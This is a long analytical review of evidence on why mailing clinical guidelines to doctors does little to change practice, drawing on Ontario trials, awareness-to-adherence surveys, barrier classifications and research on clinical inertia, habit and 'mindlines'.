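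The researchers predicted that the mailings would improve doctors' attitudes and their sense of what colleagues and experts expected, and so strengthen their intention. They did not expect a printed message to affect perceived control. For each evaluation, they sent a questionnaire to 1,512 doctors two months before the mailing and a second one six months after it to those who had replied. The doctors rated 18 statements on a seven-point scale and received 20 Canadian dollars for each completed survey.

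For *Looking inside the black box*, Grimshaw, Presseau and colleagues (2014) surveyed doctors about eye screening before and after the mailing. They got both questionnaires back from 31.3% of the doctors and could analyze 437. Before the mailing, doctors already averaged 6.29 out of 7 on intention to refer patients, 6.18 on attitude, 6.07 on social norm and 6.04 on perceived control. About 89% of doctors who answered the first survey thought their patients with diabetes should have an eye examination at least every two years. None of the four scores rose significantly after the mailing in any group.

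The average intention score was only 0.7 points below the maximum, which left little room for an increase. The evaluation was designed to be large enough to detect a change of half a standard deviation, or about 0.6 points on this scale. For scores to rise by that much, almost every doctor would have had to choose the top answer.

The thiazide survey is more informative on this point. In *A theory-based process evaluation alongside a randomised controlled trial*, Presseau, Grimshaw and colleagues (2016) analyzed responses from 426 doctors, again about 30% of those invited. Intention averaged 5.93, which left room for it to rise by more than a point, but it did not move. The confidence intervals exclude an increase of more than about 0.3 points from either the article or the card that psychologists had written specifically to strengthen intention.

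Presseau and colleagues concluded that the mailing failed because it tried to persuade doctors to do something they already strongly intended to do. That conclusion is less secure because reported prescribing was much higher than recorded prescribing. On average, the doctors said they had prescribed thiazides to 6.6 of their last ten older patients with newly diagnosed, uncomplicated high blood pressure, while the rate in the insurance records for the whole trial was about 28%. Part of the difference may come from who replied, since respondents were more likely than other doctors to belong to a university or to the College of Family Physicians of Canada. But doctors commonly overstate their adherence, and those who overstate what they do may also overstate what they intend. The researchers thought the high scores were unlikely to come from a wish to give the approved answer, because reported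 prescribing was "relatively low", even though it was more than twice the recorded rate.

The researchers could not link individual answers to individual prescribing records. In the control group, intention at the first survey accounted for 43% of the variation in prescribing at the second, but that prescribing was also self-reported. The thiazide questionnaire asked about a specific patient, a woman whose blood pressure remained high despite attempted lifestyle changes. A doctor could intend to prescribe her a thiazide and still decide against one for many actual patients.

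The doctors' written comments support that possibility. About three quarters of those who answered the open question on thiazides mentioned patients' other illnesses or allergies, and about 60% mentioned side effects such as dizziness and frequent urination. About one in nine doubted the recommendation itself, for example because they considered ACE inhibitors a better first choice. On eye screening, doctors mentioned lack of time, forgetting, the need to write a referral letter every year, and long waits for specialists. Some said patients stayed away because they believed insurance no longer covered the exam. The mailing addressed that belief, but the message reached patients only if their doctor passed it on.

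High intention is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the failed mailings. If most Ontario doctors already intended to follow the recommendations, a message urging them to do so was redundant. But only a third of the invited doctors replied, and the rest may have been less convinced. In that case, there were doctors left to persuade, and the mailing persuaded too few of them to change the results, which covered both respondents and non-respondents.

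### A box in place of a card

A single card or article is a weak intervention, but a more substantial package might do better. In December 2008, the Canadian Diabetes Association published 201 pages of new guidelines. To make them easier to use, it mailed family doctors a brightly colored box of materials on preventing heart disease in patients with diabetes. The box held a letter from the chair of the guidelines' dissemination committee, an eight-page summary, a four-page synopsis, a laminated card with a simple decision procedure, and a pad of self-assessment sheets for patients. Family doctors had helped design it.

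In *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care*, researchers randomized 4,007 Ontario practices to receive the toolkit in June 2009 or in May 2010, with the second group serving as the control until then. Among 933,789 patients, 2.5% of each group died or had a heart attack over ten months. Ten months is a short time for preventing heart attacks, but doctors could have changed their prescribing immediately, and they did not. Among patients aged 65 or over who were not yet taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, 12.4% started one in the toolkit group and 12.5% in the control group.

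The researchers also had a nurse review the charts of 1,592 high-risk patients in 80 practices for information missing from insurance records. Statin use was 88.1% in the group that had the box and 91.0% in the control group, which left little room for improvement. Blood pressure was on target for 52.8% of patients in the box group and 63.5% in the control group.

That difference was statistically significant, and so were three smaller ones, all unfavorable to the box. Doctors who were sent the box ordered fewer electrocardiograms (38.8% of patients against 40.2%) and fewer cardiac stress tests or scans (7.8% against 8.1%), and they started fewer patients on nitrates, which are drugs for angina. The researchers suggested that a box from a diabetes organization might have drawn doctors' attention away from the heart and toward other aspects of diabetes, but they acknowledged that the differences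 could be due to chance.

A simpler explanation for the heart test results is that the groups already differed before follow-up began. In the preceding ten months, 39.5% of patients in the intervention group had an electrocardiogram, against 40.8% in the control group. This gap of 1.3 points is almost the same as the later gap of 1.4, and the difference in stress tests was also there beforehand. The researchers did not adjust for earlier testing. The blood pressure result has no such baseline, but it comes from only 40 practices per group, and the researchers tested 30 outcomes, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the box did harm, though it is good evidence that the box did not help.

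Parsons, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Practice Doesn't Always Make Perfect*, asked doctors why the box had failed. They collected written comments from the 80 doctors whose charts the nurse had reviewed, and interviewed 13 others. The doctors said they had already known the guidelines, the box contained little new information, and mailing it was a weak way to reach them. Many attributed missed targets to their patients. When they saw the results of their own chart reviews, many were surprised they had not done better, and they said these results would motivate them more than the box.

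These comments describe what the doctors believed about themselves, and Parsons and colleagues point out that doctors who felt well informed had shortcomings they had not noticed. The team also had trouble finding people to interview, partly because family doctors seemed unaware of the box. The interviews took place at least a year after the last boxes were mailed, so some doctors may have forgotten it, but others may never have opened it.

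### One newsletter and unopened mail

The researchers in these trials did not check whether each doctor had read the message. For the newsletter, they relied on a 1997 telephone survey of 500 Ontario doctors, in which 71% recalled receiving *informed* and 53% of those said they read most or all issues. Zwarenstein and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors had probably read the messages. But only 38% of all the doctors surveyed said they read that much of it, and the survey was eight years old by the time of the mailings. Howie and colleagues were more cautious, noting that some doctors do not open their own mail and that the newsletter's influence may have declined.

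Low readership could hide an effect on the doctors who read the message, but only a limited one. If 38% of doctors read it and the others did not respond, a 5-point gain among readers would raise the overall rate by 1.9 points, which is above the upper limit of 1.1 for eye screening. At 38% readership, the gain among readers could be no more than about 3 points. If only one doctor in five read the message, a 5-point gain among readers would fit the data. The overall figure is the relevant one for an organization deciding whether to mail a guideline, because the organization cannot make doctors read it.

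All four trials took place in Ontario, which has public insurance, and three used the same newsletter. These three excluded more than half of the province's family doctors, mainly those who were not in active practice or saw few older patients. Each message went out once, on paper, in 2005. An email or a prompt in an electronic record might reach more doctors today, although the few direct comparisons of printed and electronic guidelines have found little difference.

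The messages also promoted care that guidelines already recommended and that most of the surveyed doctors already agreed with. The trials are therefore strong evidence against mailing family doctors another reminder of an established recommendation. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a publication reports something new to doctors, such as that a drug they prescribe every day is dangerous.

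## Where recommendations are lost between awareness and adherence

The Ontario researchers knew what they had mailed and what care patients later received, but much less about what happened in between. Other researchers have tried to find out by asking doctors whether they know a guideline, agree with it and follow it. Mailing a guideline should help most when doctors have never heard of the recommendation. It can help much less when nearly all of them already know and accept it, as surveys have found for several recommendations.

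### Four stages and two vaccines

Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (1996), in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance*, divided the path from publication to practice into four stages. Doctors become aware of a guideline, agree with it, decide to adopt it, and then adhere to it by regularly doing what it recommends at the appropriate times. The researchers tested this model on two American recommendations, to give all infants the hepatitis B vaccine and to use the acellular whooping cough vaccine for a child's fourth and fifth doses. They mailed questionnaires to 3,014 family doctors and pediatricians in nine states, and 66% replied.

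| Stage | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Acellular whooping cough vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agree | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopt | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhere | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Almost every doctor knew about the hepatitis B recommendation, but fewer than a third said they followed it. Most of the loss, 48 percentage points, came between deciding to adopt the recommendation and adhering to it. For the whooping cough vaccine, most of the loss came earlier. The share of doctors fell by 23 points between awareness and agreement, 20 between agreement and adoption, and 11 between adoption and adherence.

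More doctors adopted the hepatitis B recommendation than agreed with it, which could not happen if everyone went through the stages in order. Pathman and colleagues found that 11% of doctors had adopted it without agreeing, or about one in seven of the adopters. These doctors may have been following colleagues, a clinic's policy or parents' wishes. The researchers considered the model broadly supported, because the answers of 88% of doctors fit it at every step for hepatitis B, and those of 91% did for whooping cough. But the exceptions suggest that doctors don't always have to be convinced before they change their practice.

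Informing more doctors would probably have raised adherence only a little. Only 1.6% of the doctors did not know about the hepatitis B recommendation. If they had learned of it and then behaved like the rest, adherence would have risen by about half a percentage point. For the whooping cough vaccine, 10.2% were unaware, and the same calculation gives a gain of 4 points. A mailing might have done more by persuading doctors who knew the recommendation and disagreed with it, but that is harder than informing them.

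The survey took place after the recommendations had gone out, so dissemination presumably accounts for some of the high awareness. All four percentages, including the one for adherence, come from doctors' answers to a questionnaire. Doctors usually overstate their adherence, so the real losses at the last stage were probably larger.

### How small losses multiply

Scott and Glasziou's *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (2012) describes a longer, seven-step path, citing Glasziou and Haynes's *The paths from research to improved health outcomes* (2005). The clinician has to know about the research, accept that it should change practice, recognize which patients it applies to, feel able to provide the treatment, and remember to do so. The patient then has to agree to the treatment and keep to it. Scott and Glasziou compare this path to a leaky pipe.

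If 80% of cases get through each of the seven steps, 21% get through all of them (0.8^7). At 90% per step, 48% do. Most patients can therefore not receive a treatment even when no single step goes badly wrong.

Now suppose a mailing raises awareness from 80% to 100% while the other six steps stay at 80%. The share of patients who benefit rises from 21% to 26%. This 5-point gain is close to the median effects in the reviews of mailed material, but 80% is an arbitrary figure, so we can't conclude anything from the similarity. If awareness were already at 98%, raising it to 100% would add only half a point.

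Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one refers to the cases that got through the previous step. Surveys usually report each stage as a share of all doctors, and multiplying those shares counts the same losses more than once. For hepatitis B, multiplying the four percentages gives 16%, about half the adherence doctors reported. The calculation also does not account for doctors who skip a step, as the reluctant vaccinators did.

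Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, found 11 studies that measured awareness and agreement along with adoption, adherence or both. The studies covered 29 recommendations. Recommendations lost support at every stage, and median adherence was 34%. Awareness was high for drug treatments, vaccines and health promotion. For drug treatments, the largest loss came between adoption and adherence, as it had with hepatitis B vaccine. For medical management, the largest loss came between awareness and agreement.

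Eleven studies is a small base for a claim about guidelines in general, but later surveys in quite different health systems have found much the same. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines* (2014) reports that high awareness among primary care doctors in Indonesia did not always lead to adoption or adherence. *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* (2019) reports that 92% of doctors in a Khartoum hospital knew the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but only 58% used an up-to-date version and adherence was 38%.

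Scott and Glasziou point out that the estimate of about one third rests on self-reports. They also cite an Australian review of case records in which no more than 60% of patients received appropriate care. It seems odd that the self-reported figure is lower, given how much doctors overstate their adherence, but the likely reason is that the two figures count different things. A doctor who gives a treatment to six out of ten eligible patients may not count as regularly adhering in a survey of doctors, but a review of records would count six patients treated appropriately, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

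### The cesarean guideline in Ontario

Lomas and colleagues' 1989 study of a Canadian cesarean guideline is unusually useful because it covered awareness, agreement, knowledge, reported practice and recorded practice for the same recommendations. The guideline was a consensus statement that recommended fewer cesarean sections. In *Profile of a Consensus Development Program in Canada*, Lomas explains that his research group picked topics where practice seemed to depart from the evidence, and worked on this one with the Society of Obstetricians and Gynecologists of Canada. A panel of mostly clinicians prepared the statement. The group published it in journals and mailed it to some of the specialists it would affect.

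The researchers surveyed Ontario hospitals and obstetricians before and after the statement came out, and compared the answers with hospital discharge records. Between 87% and 94% of obstetricians knew about the statement, and 82.5% to 85% agreed with it. A third of the hospitals and obstetricians said it had changed their practice. The cesarean rate that obstetricians reported for women who had already had one fell from 72.2% to 61.1%.

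The discharge records showed much less change than obstetricians reported. Actual cesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the reported rates, and the earlier upward trend barely changed. If the 15% gap applied to women with a previous cesarean, a reported rate of 61.1% would mean an actual rate of about 70%. That error is almost as large as the improvement obstetricians reported, so the survey alone could not have shown whether their practice had changed. Lomas called the effect on actual practice minimal, though statistically significant.

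Obstetricians' attitudes were already in line with the recommendations before the statement came out, so persuasion was not the main problem. Ontario family doctors had likewise favored eye screening before the newsletter urged it. The obstetricians, however, answered only 67% of the questions about the statement's content correctly, so many of those who said they agreed with it must have been agreeing with its general aim without a firm grasp of its details. An obstetrician can believe that too many cesareans are performed and still consider each of her own justified.

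Lomas and colleagues concluded that guidelines may prepare doctors to consider a change, but that practice is unlikely to change quickly unless someone adds incentives or removes disincentives. They thought the incentives should operate locally, and soon tested local opinion leaders and feedback in a randomized trial.

### Seven kinds of barrier

In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) tried to classify everything that keeps doctors from following guidelines. They screened 5,658 titles and kept 76 articles, which contained five qualitative studies and 120 surveys. They sorted the surveys' 293 questions about possible barriers into seven kinds.

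| Barrier | What it means | Surveys | Share of doctors reporting it, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | The doctor does not know the guideline exists | 46 | 1% (asthma, measles vaccination) to 84% (US Preventive Services Task Force guidelines) |
| Lack of familiarity | The doctor does not know what it recommends | 31 | 0% (asthma) to 89% (exercise stress tests) |
| Lack of agreement | The doctor thinks the recommendation is wrong or does not fit the patients | 33 | 1% (breast examination, dietary counseling) to 91% (the antiviral drug ribavirin for children) |
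| Lack of self-efficacy | The doctor doubts that he or she can carry it out | 19 | 1% (exercise counseling) to 65% (nutrition education) |
| Lack of outcome expectancy | The doctor doubts that carrying it out will help | 8 | 8% (breast examination) to 90% (preventing alcohol abuse) |
| Inertia of previous practice | The doctor keeps to old habits or lacks the motivation to change | 14 | 23% (vaccination) to 66% (infants' sleeping position) |
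| External barriers | Something outside the doctor's knowledge and attitudes stands in the way | 34 | No overall range |

The count for lack of agreement covers objections to specific guidelines. Another 15 surveys measured objections to guidelines in general, such as the complaint that they reduce medicine to a cookbook.

A doctor can accept a recommendation and still doubt that it will work, as happens with advice to quit smoking. If doctors advise smokers to quit, the share who quit may rise from 3% to 5%, which is a large benefit across a population. But a doctor who counsels 100 smokers will see 95 of them keep smoking, and cannot tell which two of the five who quit did so because of the advice. Cabana and colleagues suggest that experiences like this lead doctors to stop counseling, even though most agree that they should do it.

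Low self-efficacy is easy to confuse with an external barrier because in both cases doctors say they can't do what the guideline asks. A doctor who has never learned how to counsel patients about alcohol lacks self-efficacy. A doctor who knows how but has no time faces an external barrier, and so does an obstetrician who wants to perform fewer elective cesareans in a hospital that has no anesthesiologist at night. More training would help only the first doctor. External barriers can also lower self-efficacy over time, because a doctor who keeps running into the same obstacle may lose confidence or stop trying.

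### What the counts can and cannot show

The third column of the table counts the surveys that covered each barrier, so it doesn't show whether unawareness matters more than doubts about outcomes when doctors ignore guidelines. Researchers asked about awareness in 46 surveys and about outcome expectancy in eight, perhaps because awareness is the easiest to ask about.

The barriers seem to rank differently by the share of doctors who reported them. The median share was 13% in the surveys on self-efficacy and 26% in those on outcome expectancy, which were fewer than half as many. Only 14 surveys covered inertia, but more than 20% of doctors reported it in every one. Even this comparison is rough, because the surveys dealt with different guidelines and different doctors.

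Seventy of the 120 surveys asked about only one kind of barrier, and none asked about more than five. If researchers ask only whether doctors have heard of a guideline, they can't discover that the doctors disagree with it or lack the staff to carry it out. Someone who relies on such a survey might fix the one problem it covered and still see no change in practice. Cabana and colleagues give the example of a reminder system, which may work well where forgetting is the only obstacle but do much less where doctors also doubt the recommendation.

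Nearly all the surveys used closed questions, so doctors could choose only from barriers that researchers had thought of. Cabana and colleagues list several that nobody had specifically investigated, including drug company representatives, discomfort with uncertainty and fear of standing out from colleagues. Interviews can reveal others. *Factors affecting general practitioners' decisions about plain radiography for back pain*, a qualitative study of when doctors order X-rays, led to a revised list that includes expecting difficult feelings from following the guideline.

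The figures within each row of the table also vary widely. Almost every doctor surveyed knew about some asthma and measles guidelines, but most of those surveyed about the Task Force's guidelines did not know them, so an average would not describe any real guideline. The review is more useful as a checklist for investigating why a particular recommendation has failed, which is how its authors recommend using it.

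### Doctors who do not know the guideline

Mailing a guideline most directly addresses lack of awareness, which is a common barrier. In 36 of the 46 surveys on the subject, at least 10% of doctors did not know the guideline existed. Cabana and colleagues report that a median of 54.5% of doctors were unaware, but they give the same number as the median response rate for those surveys, so one of the two may be a copying error.

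Doctors can be aware that a guideline exists without being familiar with its content. Only three surveys measured both awareness and familiarity, and in all three, more doctors were unfamiliar with the content than were unaware of the guideline. The figures for unfamiliarity are on the high side because, when a survey tested doctors with several questions, the reviewers used the question that the most doctors got wrong.

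A doctor who has never seen a guideline may already follow its recommendations because she learned them in training or from a colleague. Telling her about the guideline would raise awareness without changing her practice. In the revised list from the back pain study, lack of knowledge is a barrier only if doctors don't already use the guideline's criteria for making the decision.

*Canadian physicians' attitudes about and preferences regarding clinical practice guidelines* (Hayward, Guyatt and colleagues, 1997) reports a survey that asked doctors how often they used guidelines. The questionnaire went to 3,000 Canadian doctors in all specialties in 1994, and 1,878 replied. About half said they used guidelines at least once a month, and only 14% used them daily or weekly. The doctors consulted colleagues far more often than any other source, followed by review articles and textbooks. Only 32%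 said that a guideline had changed their practice in the past year. In an earlier survey of American internists, the figure was 18%.

These low figures need not mean that doctors were ignoring good advice. Some may already have been doing what the guidelines recommended, and the survey did not establish how many needed to change. Hayward and colleagues also could not attribute the low use to hostility. Most doctors trusted guidelines from medical organizations, and fewer than a quarter agreed strongly that guidelines were too rigid, oversimplified or a threat to their autonomy. The researchers concluded that the challenge was to get doctors to read, remember and use guidelines. They found no group of doctors that was especially likely or unlikely to use them.

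The doctors wanted short pamphlets, summaries and pocket cards, and 78% thought endorsement by respected colleagues was very important in deciding whether to adopt a guideline. The later Ontario trials sent doctors much the same kind of brief material, and it had no detectable effect. The trials suggest that doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which format will change what they do.

Passive dissemination can sometimes reach most of the doctors it is meant for. *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* (2024) reports that 76% of respondents regularly used a Scandinavian guideline on head injuries in children, although nobody had run a program to promote it. The researchers suggest that use was high because the guideline had no validated competitor in Scandinavia and appeared in the most common national medical journal and on the web tool doctors used most. The 76% is self-reported,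 so it is better evidence that doctors knew the guideline than that they followed it. However, an earlier report found that 55% of Swedish hospitals based their local recommendations at least partly on the guideline, which makes real influence more likely.

### Doctors who disagree

Doctors object more readily to guidelines in general than to specific ones. Cabana and colleagues found that at least 10% of doctors shared the objection in 41 of 43 cases when it was to guidelines in general, and in 29 of 47 cases when it was to a specific guideline. A survey about guidelines in general can therefore exaggerate how much resistance a particular recommendation will meet.

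Who issues the guideline also matters. In Hayward and colleagues' survey, between 51% and 77% of doctors lacked confidence in guidelines from government health ministries and insurance plans. About half thought guidelines were developed partly to cut costs. A doctor with these suspicions may reject a recommendation immediately, however good the evidence for it.

In *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?*, Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues (2009) examined what doctors object to in guidelines. They held six focus groups with a total of 30 general practitioners to discuss 56 key recommendations from 12 national guidelines. The Dutch College of General Practitioners, which issued the guidelines, does much more than mail them out. It provides two-page summaries, electronic decision tools and patient leaflets, and continuing education earns official credit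 only if it is based on these guidelines.

The doctors generally knew the guidelines existed, but for 46% of the recommendations they did not know the content well. They might know which drug the guideline recommended, for example, but not the dose. The college was issuing eight to ten new or revised guidelines a year, which may have been more than the doctors could absorb.

Disagreement came up for 68% of the recommendations, more than any other barrier. The doctors usually objected that a recommendation did not fit some of their patients, especially those with several illnesses, or that its benefits did not outweigh its harms. For 23% of recommendations, they questioned the evidence. Unclear wording was a problem for 32%, and organizational obstacles were a problem for 36%. For instance, the guideline on urinary tract infections called for a diagnostic test that did not work well in out-of-hours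 clinics.

The 68% is a share of recommendations, not of doctors. The researchers counted a barrier if it came up in the discussion of a recommendation, so a few vocal doctors could have raised many of them. The participants were volunteers who had received the recommendations a week before meeting to discuss what stood in the way of following them. People in that position will find objections that might never occur to them while seeing patients.

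A later Dutch survey, *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* (2011), found much less disagreement. Of about 260 general practitioners, 97% found the college's guidelines useful and 94% believed they rested on sound evidence. This is compatible with the earlier result if most doctors approve of most recommendations but nearly every recommendation has some patients it doesn't suit. Together, the two results rule out any simple statement about how much doctors disagree with guidelines.

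The focus groups did establish that barriers differ between recommendations, even within the same guideline. Lugtenberg and colleagues found that each of the 56 recommendations had its own combination of barriers. Reported adherence also differed in the 2011 survey, where doctors said they followed recommendations about referring patients 94% of the time on average and recommendations about education or rehabilitation 57% of the time. *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline* (2023), a survey on the Dutch eczema guideline, also found that both reported adherence and barriers varied strongly between recommendations. Asking doctors only whether they follow "the guideline" would hide these differences.

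Some disagreement is also justified. Guideline panels rely on trials that often exclude patients with several diseases, so a doctor who departs from a recommendation for such a patient may be reading the evidence correctly. New research can also overtake a guideline. Chaillet, Dubé and colleagues (2007), in *Identifying barriers and facilitators towards implementing guidelines to reduce caesarean section rates*, interviewed 27 obstetricians in three Montreal hospitals. The obstetricians' reasons for not following advice on vaginal breech delivery included a large trial that had favored planned cesareans.

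*Beyond the threshold*, an article on how clinicians use evidence during their work, adds that a doctor may consult a guideline and set it aside because it does not seem to apply to the patient. A study that checks only whether the patient got the recommended treatment will count that as a failure. The losses between agreement and adherence therefore include some good decisions, and surveys of doctors cannot show how many.

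### Explanations and excuses

Almost everything known about barriers comes from asking doctors. Adams and colleagues reviewed ten studies, including the one on cesareans, and found that self-reports overstated adherence by a median of 27 percentage points. Errors that large are a problem for barrier surveys too.

Suppose a doctor gives the recommended care to 50% of her eligible patients but believes the figure is 77%. If a researcher asks what gets in the way, she can offer reasons for the 23% she knows about. She can't explain the other 27%, because she thinks those patients received the care. The survey therefore misses the larger part of the gap and its cause, which might be forgetting, habit or a misunderstanding of the guideline.

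The Dutch figures fit this pattern loosely. On average, doctors in the 2011 survey believed they followed treatment recommendations 77% of the time. Lugtenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which Dutch general practitioners followed the national guidelines in about two-thirds of their prescribing decisions. The two figures cover different recommendations, so the difference of about 10 points is only suggestive.

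When doctors do know that they have fallen short, the social pressure that may lead them to overstate their adherence could also lead them to give a more respectable reason for the lapse. It is easier to blame a shortage of equipment than to admit to having forgotten, especially when a survey supplies a list of obstacles. Adams and colleagues did not test this, but in the studies they reviewed, doctors who explained their lapses often pointed to obstacles beyond their control, such as lawsuits, missing supplies and administrative problems.

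*In guidelines physicians trust?* (2020) reports similar answers from 46 German doctors about type 2 diabetes. Of these doctors, 93% said that patients' inability to follow the treatment was frequently or very often a reason for departing from the guideline, and 78% cited patients' lack of motivation. They gave one of the lowest ratings to their own lack of confidence in starting complex treatments. The Canadian doctors who received the diabetes toolkit had also blamed their patients.

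The doctors may still have been partly right to blame patients. Scott and Glasziou estimate that patients follow, on average, no more than half of the treatment that doctors appropriately recommend, so patients' behavior is an obstacle to good control of diabetes. Doctors also sometimes give reasons that don't flatter them. The Montreal obstetricians admitted that some of them had lost the skill to use forceps, and that under some payment arrangements a cesarean was easier to schedule and brought in more money.

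The Montreal interviews also show that the reason doctors give for a choice may do little to explain or predict it, since the same reason could support the opposite choice. Most obstetricians who mentioned lawsuits said that fear of them discouraged listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals during labor, as the guideline recommended. Continuous electronic monitoring produces a paper record that they could show in court. But some thought that the same fear could favor listening at intervals, since the paper record is hard to interpret and following the guideline is the best defense against a malpractice charge.

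A better test would be to ask doctors about barriers and then check their records. If lack of time keeps doctors from following a recommendation, those who complain of it should adhere less than colleagues who see similar patients and don't complain. If both groups adhere equally, the doctors who complain may still be short of time, but that doesn't explain the gap between awareness and adherence. Even a difference wouldn't prove that lack of time is the cause, because doctors who haven't followed the recommendation may complain more to justify it.

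The most convincing evidence would come from removing a barrier in some practices and leaving it in place in others. Trials of strategies tailored to local obstacles come close. They show that such programs help somewhat, but not that doctors identified the right obstacles, since a program of visits and reminders might have worked just as well without asking doctors about obstacles at all.

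## Why clinicians who agree still do not act

Most of the doctors in the Canadian surveys agreed with the recommendations, but many of their patients never received the recommended care. If the obstacle is how doctors work rather than what they believe, another document urging them to act won't remove it. Researchers have proposed several such obstacles, but the evidence for them is uneven. Some show up in patients' records, while others are inferred from simulations, a few closely observed practices or general theories of behavior.

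### Clinical inertia

High blood pressure, high cholesterol and early diabetes often cause no symptoms, so patients rarely ask for more treatment and the doctor has to act on a measurement. In *Clinical inertia* (2001), Phillips and colleagues pointed out that an abnormal measurement is generally reason enough to treat without further tests, but that doctors often don't. They defined clinical inertia as health care providers' failure to start or intensify treatment when it is indicated.

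The definition of therapeutic inertia assumes that dissemination has already succeeded. According to *The concept and definition of therapeutic inertia in hypertension in primary care*, a review of how researchers use the term, Phillips applied it only where the target was clear, good evidence showed that reaching it helps, effective treatment was available, and a guideline had been widely distributed. The term does not describe a doctor who is uninformed about the target.

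Phillips and colleagues proposed three causes for this failure to act. Doctors overestimate the care they provide. They use "soft" reasons to leave treatment unchanged, such as that the patient's control is improving or the target is almost reached. And their training and how their practices are organized do not prepare them to keep adjusting treatment until the patient reaches the target.

Soft reasons for not acting do harm mostly because doctors can use them repeatedly. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so a doctor who sees a reading slightly above target can sensibly wait for the next visit. But the same reason will be available then too. If doctors step up treatment at 30% of the visits where a reading is too high, 24% of patients will go through four such visits with no change (0.7^4), even though each decision to wait looked reasonable.

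Overestimation fits the definition less well. Inertia is defined as recognizing a problem and failing to act, but a doctor who wrongly believes that most of her patients are on target has missed the problem. Adams and colleagues showed that overestimation is common, but not that it causes inertia. Phillips arrived at the definition by deduction, and later writers added clinical uncertainty and competing demands to the list of causes. There is still little agreement about the causes. *Clinical inertia in general practice, a matter of debate*, a study of 114 Belgian general practitioners, cites an estimate that doctors account for 50% of inertia, patients for 30% and the health system for 20%, but also cites others that put the doctors' share as high as 75%.

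Researchers have measured clinical inertia, which is when treatment stays the same even though a patient's measurements indicate that it should change. *Clinical inertia in asthma* cites an observational study of about 1,500 patients with high blood pressure and 500 doctors, in which 30% of the patients had inertia that needed correcting. *Clinical inertia and treatment intensification among patients with type ii diabetes mellitus* found inertia in 31.4% of patients at an Ethiopian hospital (confidence interval 25.9% to 36.8%). The two figures are probably similar by coincidence, because studies define inertia differently. *Therapeutic Inertia in Lipid-Lowering Treatment*, a 2026 review, warns that these differences make comparisons between studies problematic.

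A record of unchanged treatment doesn't show why the doctor didn't change it. The closest thing to direct evidence is a telemonitoring study, also cited in the asthma article, in which doctors received an alert when a patient's average blood pressure at home had been high for two weeks. More than half of the doctors said they did not step up treatment because they judged the pressure acceptable. The alerts told these doctors far more about the patient in question than a mailed guideline would. Their explanation is still a self-report, and they may have been right about some patients.

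### Decisions made without deliberation

A family doctor may choose a first drug for high blood pressure hundreds of times in a career, in the same room and on the same screen. Psychologists would expect much of this to become habit. *Exploring the role of competing demands and routines*, an interview study on diabetes care, defines a habit as a learned tendency to act automatically in response to a particular cue in the setting. For example, the sight of a soap dispenser may prompt a nurse to wash her hands without deciding to.

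*Habit Formation to Enhance Implementation of Evidence-based Practice* describes habits forming in four phases. A person decides to act, acts on the decision, repeats the action whenever the same cues are present, and eventually does it automatically in response to the cues. On this account, a slow, deliberate process and a fast, automatic one guide behavior in parallel. Reading a guideline may change what a doctor would choose if she stopped to think. But the same cues, such as a high reading or a familiar drug name, are still there at the next appointment, and she may respond to them as she always has.

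The main quantitative evidence is a meta-analysis by Potthoff and colleagues, which pooled nine studies with 1,975 health professionals and found a correlation of 0.35 between habit and everyday clinical behavior. That is a substantial link for a psychological measure, but it means the two share only about 12% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people form habits by doing things often. A doctor who examines patients' feet at every diabetes visit will come to do it automatically, so a survey will show that habit and frequency are correlated. *Planning to be routine* examined six recommended tasks in diabetes care and found that professionals who planned when and how to do them were more likely to report doing them. Planning was linked to behavior through habit. That fits the four phases, but the behavior was again self-reported.

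None of this directly tests whether old habits stop doctors from following new recommendations. A correlation between habit and doing a task shows that habit can support good care. *Creatures of habit*, an article calling for more research on habit, suggests that much clinical behavior that falls short of best practice may be habitual, but says researchers have paid this little attention. The Ontario surveys, for instance, did not measure habit, so it is a plausible but untested explanation for why doctors who strongly intended to prescribe thiazides mostly prescribed something else. Asking doctors about their habits doesn't help much, because people are poor at reporting what they do without thinking.

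### Knowledge shared among colleagues

In *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, Gabbay and le May (2004) observed and interviewed staff and read documents over two years at two general practices, one in the south of England and one in the north. Nine doctors, three nurses, a phlebotomist and other medical staff at one practice provided the initial data, and the researchers used the second practice to check the model they were developing. They deliberately chose highly respected practices.

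These doctors rarely looked anything up. *Exploring How Evidence is Used in Care Through an Organizational Ethnography* quotes the finding that they normally thought it "neither necessary nor helpful" to consult guidelines or other evidence directly in their daily work. They relied instead on what Gabbay and le May called mindlines, or "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines". They built these partly from training, experience and brief reading, but mainly from dealings with one another, respected colleagues, patients and drug company representatives.

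A mailed guideline may have an effect mostly when someone talks about it. Suppose one doctor in a practice of five reads it and convinces the others. All five may change what they do, although a survey would find that only one had read the document. But if the first doctor tells the others that it doesn't suit patients like theirs, they may reject it without reading it. Drug representatives can also join these conversations, and they usually visit more often than guideline panels publish.

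Two practices are too few to show how common this is, but *10 years of mindlines*, a systematic review, reports that much later research confirmed that doctors rarely consult written guidelines when they make clinical decisions. It is harder to tell whether relying on mindlines leads to worse care. Doctors can follow a guideline they never open, so observing how they reach decisions doesn't show how many patients miss recommended care as a result.

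A more recent German study, *Guidelines or mindlines?*, shows how inaction can conceal disagreement. The researchers interviewed general practitioners in Berlin and Brandenburg about a new guideline on chronic kidney disease. They had recruited doctors motivated to practice evidence-based medicine, and expected to find technical obstacles that they could remove. Instead, the doctors questioned whether the diagnosis mattered to their patients, and did not use the guideline as intended. Gabbay and le May had seen English doctors react the same way to a 2006 guideline on the disease.

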